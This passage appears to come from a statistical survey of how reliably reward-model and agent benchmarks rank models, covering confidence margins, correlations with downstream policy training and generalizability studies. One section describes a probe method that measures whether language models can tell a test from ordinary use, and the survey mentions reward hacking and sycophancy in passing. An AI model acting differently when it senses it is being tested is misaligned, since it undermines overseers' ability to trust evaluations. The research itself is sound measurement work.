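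These margins account only for the choice of prompts. Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models in which both members have the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of training passes, so they presumably differ only in their random seeds. One pair scored 72.9 and 71.9, and the other 60.0 and 59.1. The paper also gives scores for 17 models in two places, and a model's two scores differ by up to 0.6 points. For language model judges, the leaderboard reports the better of two prompting methods. If both methods were equally good, picking the higher score would add roughly half a point on average.

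### What RewardBench 2 predicted

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results across seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. They used a relatively weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the responses because the stronger models they tried got so many right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The correlation therefore applies to a setting where differences between reward models are easy to see. Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality was the strongest predictor of these results, while focus and ties were weaker predictors.

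In the PPO study with 17 reward models, the team started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 over nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and similar prompts, decent quality | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage and similar prompts, poor quality | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
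| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but the policies trained on them barely improved. All three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tulu and this Llama model share a base model and differ only in their later training, so lineage here means something narrower than a shared developer or model family. The gap remained when the team repeated the training with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

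Across all 17 reward models, the published benchmark scores and PPO results have a correlation of 0.72. Most of that comes from one model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark and ruined the policy trained with it. Without that model, the correlation falls to 0.21. Among the nine decent models with matching lineage and prompts, the correlation is −0.26, with a 95% interval from about −0.79 to 0.49. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6.

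A larger sample of prompts would not help rank the decent reward models if they really produce equally good policies. The team also reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, which may have hidden some differences between the models.

### Votes and automatic checks in PPE

PPE consists of two tests. One uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on pairs of responses from 20 language models. The other uses 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each prompt, all from the same language model. It excludes most prompts on which that model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong. It measures accuracy on five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong response.

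If the votes are independent, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about ±0.7 points, or slightly more because the score leaves out ties. That is about a third of the margin on RewardBench 2. But each label is one person's opinion, which keeps scores low. The best result, from a panel of language model judges, was 68.6%.

To find out what these benchmark scores predict, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had nine reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The team turned each model's rewards into preference pairs and used them to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model directly to pairs without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained policies and a few untrained models. The trained policies received Elo ratings from 1172 to 1216,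 with margins of about ±10. With a 44-point difference, the best policy would win about 56% of votes against the worst.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these ratings. The highest reported correlation, about 0.8, came from giving more weight to each reward model's weaker categories. Average accuracy on the automatic checks also predicted the ratings, though less well, and mathematics was the most useful of the five subjects. A reward model's agreement with the overall ranking of the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the ratings. A reward model can rank those language models correctly on average while making many mistakes on individual pairs, and DPO learns from individual pairs.

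This comparison favored the human votes, because the outcome was also measured by votes on the same website, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same collection of votes as the test. When the team adjusted the ratings for response style, the correlations with the human-vote scores fell slightly and those with the automatic checks did not change. A developer who wants a policy that solves problems correctly may find the automatic checks more useful than this experiment suggests.

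The correlations are also imprecise because there were only nine reward models. The paper's headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. It is among the highest of many the team calculated, including seven measures in seven categories for the votes alone. With nine reward models and no real relationship, about one correlation in 40 would exceed 0.67 by chance.

Liu and colleagues used even fewer reward models. They compared the benchmark scores of four with the performance of policies trained on each, and found a correlation of 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. The reported p-values of 0.07 and 0.51 imply about 12 data points, which fits four reward models on three kinds of task. If those 12 points are treated as independent, the confidence intervals run from −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.42 to 0.70 for RewardBench. They overlap too much to show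 which benchmark predicts policy performance better. The team also used RM-Bench scores from the hard comparisons for mathematics and safety, but from the ordinary ones for code.

### A claim of robust rankings

*Personalized RewardBench* contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of what one user wants from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that follows the list and one that avoids it. The paper calls its ranking of six reward models robust because the margins are about ±3 points in each domain.

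The table below shows the six models' scores averaged over the three domains, with margins of about ±1.7 points. The last two columns rank the models by the quality of the responses they selected and the quality of the responses written by a small policy trained with each model.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 71.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.6% | 5 | 4 |
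| Skywork-V2-1B | 67.1% | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 67.0% | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2-20B | 66.1% | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.5% | 2 | 2 |

The intervals show that InternLM2-1.8B is the least accurate of the six and that InternLM2-7B is probably the most accurate. They don't establish the order of the other four, two of which are only 0.1 points apart. The order also varies by domain. Skywork-V2-8B ranks first on arts and entertainment, fifth on lifestyle and second on society.

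The paper also checks whether paraphrasing the responses matters, and the accuracies from that check cast more doubt on the order of the models. On the original responses, Skywork-V2-8B scores 62.0% in the check instead of 68.6%, InternLM2-20B scores 59.7% instead of 66.1%, and InternLM2-1.8B scores 59.5% instead of 54.5%. These differences are about three times the margin of error, and the intervals don't account for whatever caused them.

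The intervals also don't measure how well the benchmark predicts downstream results. They reflect the number of questions, whereas the uncertainty in the correlation between accuracy and downstream quality comes mainly from the number of reward models. That rank correlation is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. A random ranking of the six models would do at least as well 33% and 25% of the time, respectively. With so few models, a correlation has to reach 0.83 to be significant even in a one-sided test. If the true correlation were 0.37, detecting it with 80% power would take nearly 60 models.

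The paper puts more emphasis on NDCG, a measure that gives most of its weight to the top of the list. The benchmark scores 0.918 on it for best-of-16, out of a maximum of 1. But with six models, any list that puts the best model first scores at least 0.899, even if the other five are in reverse order, and a random list has a one in six chance of putting that model first. The benchmark identified the best model but ranked the second-best last.

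### Where benchmarks disagree

Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently because of sampling error, because they cover different tasks or because their labels are based on different criteria. Adding more prompts reduces only the sampling error.

The table shows the results of InternLM2's 7-billion and 20-billion-parameter reward models on several benchmarks, along with the ratings of the policies trained on them in the PPE experiment.

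| Test | InternLM2-7B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 60 | 63 |
| RMB | 67.1 | 62.9 |
| Personalized RewardBench | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Elo rating of the trained policy | 1204 | 1173 |

The difference on RM-Bench could easily be due to chance. The difference on PPE comes entirely from code, where the larger model scores 58% and the smaller one 44%. On the other four subjects combined, the smaller model is half a point ahead. Anyone who needs a reward model for coding should therefore give little weight to the smaller model's lead on RMB.

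The benchmarks disagree more about Skywork's models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is 12th among the leading models on RewardBench 2 and 14th of 19 on RMB. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, while its sibling built on Qwen3-8B scores 78.4. But on RMGAP, Zhou and Li found that the Qwen version got 70.0% of pairs right and the Llama version 68.0%. Land and Bikel's label audit had already raised doubts about the Llama version's RewardBench 2 score, because the model agreed unusually often with labels that appeared to be wrong.

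Part of the disagreement may come from which language models wrote the responses. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that each reward model tended to favour responses from the model it was built from or from closely related models. A benchmark with responses from only one or two language models could therefore raise some reward models' scores and lower others' on every new sample of prompts. RewardBench 2 uses responses from 20 language models, while most of the responses in RM-Bench come from GPT-4o.

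High correlations between benchmarks can hide these differences. Across the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, RewardBench 2 has a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench, 0.97 with RewardBench and 0.89 with PPE's human votes. But the 17 include three very poor models, some of them trained on reversed preferences, and agreement that these are bad doesn't help anyone choose between good models. Among the nine decent models with matching lineage and prompts, the correlation with the human votes falls to 0.42.

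### Choosing the most informative pairs

In January 2026, Luo and colleagues introduced Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition, which saves labels by testing reward models only on their sharpest disagreements. They took 1,000 prompts, collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models, and had ten reward models score them all. They then rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B, the discrepancy on responses y₁ and y₂ is

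|[s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂)] − [s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂)]|

where s is the rescaled score. If A puts the first response ahead by 0.6 and B puts the second ahead by 0.3, the discrepancy is 0.9. For each pair of reward models, the method selects the k response pairs with the largest discrepancies, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decides which response is better. A reward model wins if it agrees with the judge and its opponent doesn't. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the wins into a ranking.

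Ten reward models form 45 pairs, so k = 10 requires 450 judgements, whereas labelling every possible pair of responses would have taken 10,000. Even with k = 5, or 225 judgements, the ranking was very similar to the one with k = 100. Those two rankings used the same prompts and responses. As a stronger test of reliability, the team repeated the whole process five times with new prompts and responses, and most reward models kept the same rank or moved by one place. The ranking varied much more when the team chose the ten response pairs for each pair of reward models at random, as expected, since ordinary models disagree on only a few of any ten random pairs.

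The ranking is repeatable, but it doesn't measure ordinary accuracy. When two reward models disagree on a pair, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on such pairs must add up to 100%. The ten models agreed with the judge on 24.9% to 91.6% of their selected pairs, averaging 49.9%. A score of 24.9% therefore means that the judge usually agreed with the other model in the reward model's sharpest disagreements with these nine, not that the reward model is usually wrong. Adding a few weak models to the comparison would raise its score.

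Selecting only the largest disagreements causes this problem, since a random sample of disagreements would still give an unbiased estimate of the accuracy gap. Model A could win 55% of all disagreements and still lose eight of the ten largest, in which case the competition would rank model B higher.

This may be why the results differ so much from those of RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on that benchmark but last of the ten models here, where Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked first. Among the seven reward models in both published lists, the rank correlation is −0.32. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well some models generalize. It could also mean that extreme disagreements measure something other than average performance. A developer worried about reward hacking has reason to care about these disagreements, since training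 may push a policy toward the responses that a reward model overrates most.

The rescaling may also affect the ranking, because it depends on the highest and lowest scores that a reward model gave to any response. A single outlier can shrink all the model's other score differences, and the selected pairs would then be mostly those whose two responses got very different scores from the other reward model. The choice of judge seems less important, because three language models agreed with one another on 94.5% to 96% of 200 selected pairs, and with the majority of three human researchers on 92.5% to 94.5%.

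The number of judgements needed grows quickly with the number of reward models. At k = 10, adding an 11th model to the competition takes 100 new judgements, and a leaderboard of 100 models would need 49,500 in total. New models also need new pairs, because the existing pairs come from disagreements among earlier models. Two new models might agree on all 450 original pairs and differ widely on others.

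## What variance studies of similar AI evaluations found

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full generalizability study with reward models as the object of measurement, so the variance components of a reward model benchmark are unknown. In the closest work, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the variance of reward scores into between-prompt and within-prompt parts. They did this for one reward model at a time, so the split does not show how well a ranking of many models would repeat. Researchers have estimated variance components for AI agents, for probes of a model's internal state and for language models that grade answers. These studies show which facets can dominate an AI evaluation, but the sizes of the components may differ for reward models.

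### Agents and the models inside them

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 agent benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index. The HAL data contain 29,923 attempts at tasks by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. For each HAL benchmark, the team modelled the log-odds that model m completes task i in scaffold a as a sum of effects:

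ln(p / (1 − p)) = β + u_i + u_m + u_a + u_im + u_ia + u_ma

They estimated the variance components with Bayesian methods, as noted earlier. With n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

Eρ²(models) = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²im/n_i + σ²ma/n_a + σ²e/(n_i·n_a))

A company choosing an agent to deploy needs a ranking of model-and-scaffold pairs instead. For that purpose, a better scaffold or a good match between model and scaffold is part of the signal:

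Eρ²(systems) = (σ²m + σ²a + σ²ma) / (σ²m + σ²a + σ²ma + (σ²im + σ²ia + σ²e)/n_i)

On the same data, the formula for fixed systems gave reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994, while the formula for the underlying models gave reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841. An unlimited number of tasks would raise the models' reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

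The team also measured how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models on the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

Using more benchmarks helped far more than adding tasks. A ranking of models from a single benchmark had a projected reliability of about 0.44, and spreading the same number of tasks over all nine HAL benchmarks raised it to 0.75. Under the team's formula, these figures imply that about five sixths of the error in the single-benchmark ranking comes from models changing their relative positions between benchmarks. They also imply that reliability could not exceed about 0.82 with any number of benchmarks, if the total number of tasks and the scaffolds stay the same.

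Running all of HAL costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71.

Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of model ability against results on four other agent benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of HAL scores. But each check included only six to 20 models, and many neighbouring models in the pooled ranking still had roughly even odds of being in either order.

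### The likely counterparts for reward models

Most reward models have no scaffold, but a benchmark can fix other conditions that favour some reward models over others. One is the labeller, whose tastes can limit reliability, as the D-study formulas showed. The source of the responses could have a similar effect, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour responses from related language models. The benchmark itself is another, because its makers choose the domains, the labelling rules and the number of responses each reward model must rank.

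These effects could be much smaller than those of scaffolds, which change what a model can do. A new labeller changes only which of a reward model's choices count as right.

Anand's study of language models as judges gives some idea of how much the choice of labeller matters. Nine judges graded answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench questions, the ceiling on reliability with a single judge was 0.60. It rose to 0.80 when Anand excluded a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. In a separate panel, judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. A benchmark maker who uses several language models as labellers should therefore choose them from different families.

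The choice of judge mattered much less when judges compared two answers instead of grading one. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1, although this experiment had only 11 systems. Labels from direct comparisons may therefore depend less on the labeller than labels from separate grades. Comparisons also introduced position bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

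### One wording or many

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* examines a method for measuring whether a language model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers present the same tasks once as part of an evaluation and once as everyday use, then calculate the average difference in the model's internal activations. The score is how well this difference separates new examples of the two situations.

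The study combined six wordings of each kind into 36 wrappers and applied them to four Qwen2.5 models. Adding wrappers would make the model ranking far more reliable, while adding test items would barely help. The choice of wrapper could even change whether larger models appeared to score higher or lower. The correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15.

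The analysis also has to reflect how researchers built the wrappers. Treating all 36 wrappers as independent gave a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, but the correct figure was 0.257, because they reuse only six wordings of each kind. The RMGAP benchmark has a similar structure, so a G-study of it would need separate facets for requests, versions and wordings. Zhou and Li measure whether each reward model ranks the four responses consistently across paraphrases, so their data could help estimate the effect of wording.

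### How many models a G-study needs

The probe study's reliability of 0.018 for one wrapper and one sample of items comes from only four models. With two other model series included, the same analysis gave reliabilities from 0.012 to 0.263. In a separate analysis across model families, adding a fourth family raised the coefficient from 0.00002 to 0.640. All the models in that family had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the increase came mostly from having a more varied group of models, not from better measurement.

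*Safety Under Scaffolding* had the same problem despite collecting 60,112 scored evaluations. It tested six models, but the main G-study used only five because one lacked usable results on a benchmark. The coefficient was 0.25 in that analysis, 0.37 with all six models and a method that allows for missing results, 0.58 without the benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and 0 on the data before exclusions. The interaction between models and benchmarks was the largest component, at 59% of the random variance.

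More evaluations of the same five models would have done little to narrow the interval. In a simple design with so many comparisons that the error variance is known almost exactly, the limits of the 95% interval are

1 − (1 − estimated Eρ²) × q / (n_m − 1)

where n_m is the number of models and q is the 2.5th or 97.5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with n_m − 1 degrees of freedom. For five models and an estimate of 0.25, this gives an interval from 0 to 0.91, close to the published 0 to 0.88. The table shows the intervals for an estimate of 0.80.

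| Models in the G-study | 95% interval for reliability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44–0.98 |
| 10 | 0.58–0.94 |
| 20 | 0.65–0.91 |
| 30 | 0.68–0.89 |
| 50 | 0.71–0.87 |
| 100 | 0.74–0.85 |

A G-study with five or ten reward models therefore can't distinguish a mediocre benchmark from an excellent one. About 30 models are enough for a margin of roughly 0.1, if they are independent draws from the group of interest. Many public reward models are related, so the number needed is probably higher. Anand's 42 systems, for instance, were 14 models with three prompt set-ups each. When Anand treated the underlying model as the object of measurement, the single-judge ceiling on MT-Bench fell from 0.60 to 0.40.

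*AI Cartography* (2026) uses a statistical model of benchmark scores that can account for similarities between related language models. It includes separate random effects for a language model's architecture, contributor and deployment settings. A study of reward models could include random effects for the base model and the training data.

### Dividing a budget among judges

If the choice of labeller affects the results, a benchmark maker has to decide how to divide the work among several labellers. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem for language models that grade answers. Five models answered each of MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times, and the same five models graded every answer from 1 to 10.

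The team separated the variation between answers to one question (σ²g) from the judges' offsets (σ²o) and the remaining noise (σ²e). A judge's offset is the difference between its average grade for a model and the panel's average. The table shows the variance of a model's score with B judge calls on each of n questions. It omits the variation between questions, which is the same for every method. The last column shows how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice when the team redrew the grades 5,000 times with B = 5.

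| Method | Variance | Different top model |
|---|---|---|
| One judge grades everything | σ²o + (σ²g + σ²e) / nB | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | (σ²g + σ²o + σ²e) / nB | 32.8% |
| All five judges for each answer | (5σ²g + σ²e) / nB | 27.2% |
| Judges take turns | (σ²g + σ²e) / nB | 20.0% |

Having the judges take turns works best because their offsets cancel and every call grades a new answer. It costs no more than using a single judge, but its advantage over the other multi-judge methods depends on the benchmark. On MindEval, which tests mental health support, using a single judge changed the top model in 20% of draws, while the other three methods never did.

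Reward model benchmark designers can rotate labellers across pairs in the same way. Reward models that output numbers don't write new answers, so σ²g is zero and the table shows no advantage for rotation over having the whole panel label each pair. The remaining advantage is that, as already described for single labels, the same budget covers more pairs.

The offsets exaggerate how much judges disturb a ranking, because they include general leniency, which shifts every model's score equally. Based on the team's table of average grades, about 61% of the offset variance on MT-Bench is leniency shared across the five models, and the other 39% changes their relative positions. Counting only that 39%, reliability with one judge is at most about 0.57. This is close to Anand's 0.60 for the same benchmark, though an estimate from five models is very uncertain.

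Anand calculated the best way to divide a fixed budget of judge calls when every judge grades every item. On MT-Bench, the best design was 30 questions with four judges for 120 calls per system, and 108 questions with ten judges for 1,080 calls. At every budget, it was best to have each judge grade each item only once.

A bias that all the judges share remains however the work is divided between items and judges. Anand tested this on SummEval, a set of article summaries that human experts had rated. Going from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but agreement with the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

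### Three statistics that researchers can misread

Some researchers assess a model judge with older reliability statistics that don't require correct answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested three of these statistics on answers whose correct verdicts were known. Zhu built short science answers from lists of ten facts, leaving some facts out, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 which facts each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, almost always by marking a missing fact as present.

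Zhu then calculated each statistic twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones. The table shows the results with a pass mark of five facts. (KR-20 doesn't use a pass mark.)

| Measure | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pass-or-fail decisions that were right | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Φ(λ) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

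KR-20 measures how consistently the ten facts rank the answers, and its formula has no term for the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A generalizability study avoids this failure only if it varies the judge or the wording of the judge's instructions.

A coefficient depends on the group being measured even when the judge varies, so Zhu recommends reporting the group's spread alongside it. The same caution applies to Yagubyan's finding that judges' scores have a reliability of 0.58 to 0.77, because the responses in that study were similar in quality.

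Φ(λ) is a version of the index of dependability for tests with a pass mark λ:

Φ(λ) = average of (universe score − λ)² / average of (observed score − λ)²

Φ(λ), an index from generalizability theory, is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, but it can be mistaken for the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision. Using generalizability theory doesn't prevent this error, so the index still has to be interpreted correctly.

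Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a decision would match the one based on an answer's true score across a larger collection of facts. It therefore counts the choice of ten facts as a source of error, which is why even perfect verdicts scored only 0.78. Generalizability theory partly avoids this problem because an evaluator can hold the checklist fixed, so the choice of facts no longer counts as error. But the result still wouldn't show how often the judge is right, because measuring that requires correct labels.

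Zhu's numbers come from one judge and 13 groups of related answers, but the algebra behind the failures applies generally. A reward model accuracy test avoids part of the problem because it compares every choice with a label. It still has the "problem of one" if all the labels come from a single source.

### The data a reward model G-study would need

A variance study needs a table of every reward model's score for every response, because average accuracies don't reveal the interactions. Suppose researchers took 50 reward models and 500 prompts, with four responses per prompt from different language models. Each reward model would score 2,000 responses, which form 3,000 pairs from the same prompt. If 30 people shared the labelling equally and three people labelled each pair, each person would label 300 pairs.

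Labels are the expensive part of this design, but the researchers need to collect them only once. They can compare a reward model's stored choice with any number of people's labels without running the model again. Collecting several labels per pair, with different people labelling different pairs, would show how much the ranking depends on the labeller. A cheaper start would be to run many public reward models on MultiPref, which already has several labels per pair. The researchers would have to exclude models trained on those pairs.

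Generative reward models also need at least two fresh runs of each comparison in each order. A study that ranks the underlying language models would need several versions of the instructions as well. A study of training recipes would need several trained models per recipe.

The same data could show whether a reward model's strengths and weaknesses repeat. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) similarly measures each language model's profile of preferences across outcomes instead of its average. For reward models, the profile could be accuracy in areas such as mathematics and safety, which would help developers who need a reward model for one area.

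Benchmarks can be analysed together even if some reward models are not evaluated on all of them. In the HAL data, nine models appear on all nine benchmarks and one scaffold appears on eight. This overlap helped Hardy and colleagues analyse the benchmarks together despite many missing combinations. If RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and PPE all published item-level results for a few dozen of the same reward models, researchers could estimate how much the ranking depends on the choice of benchmark.
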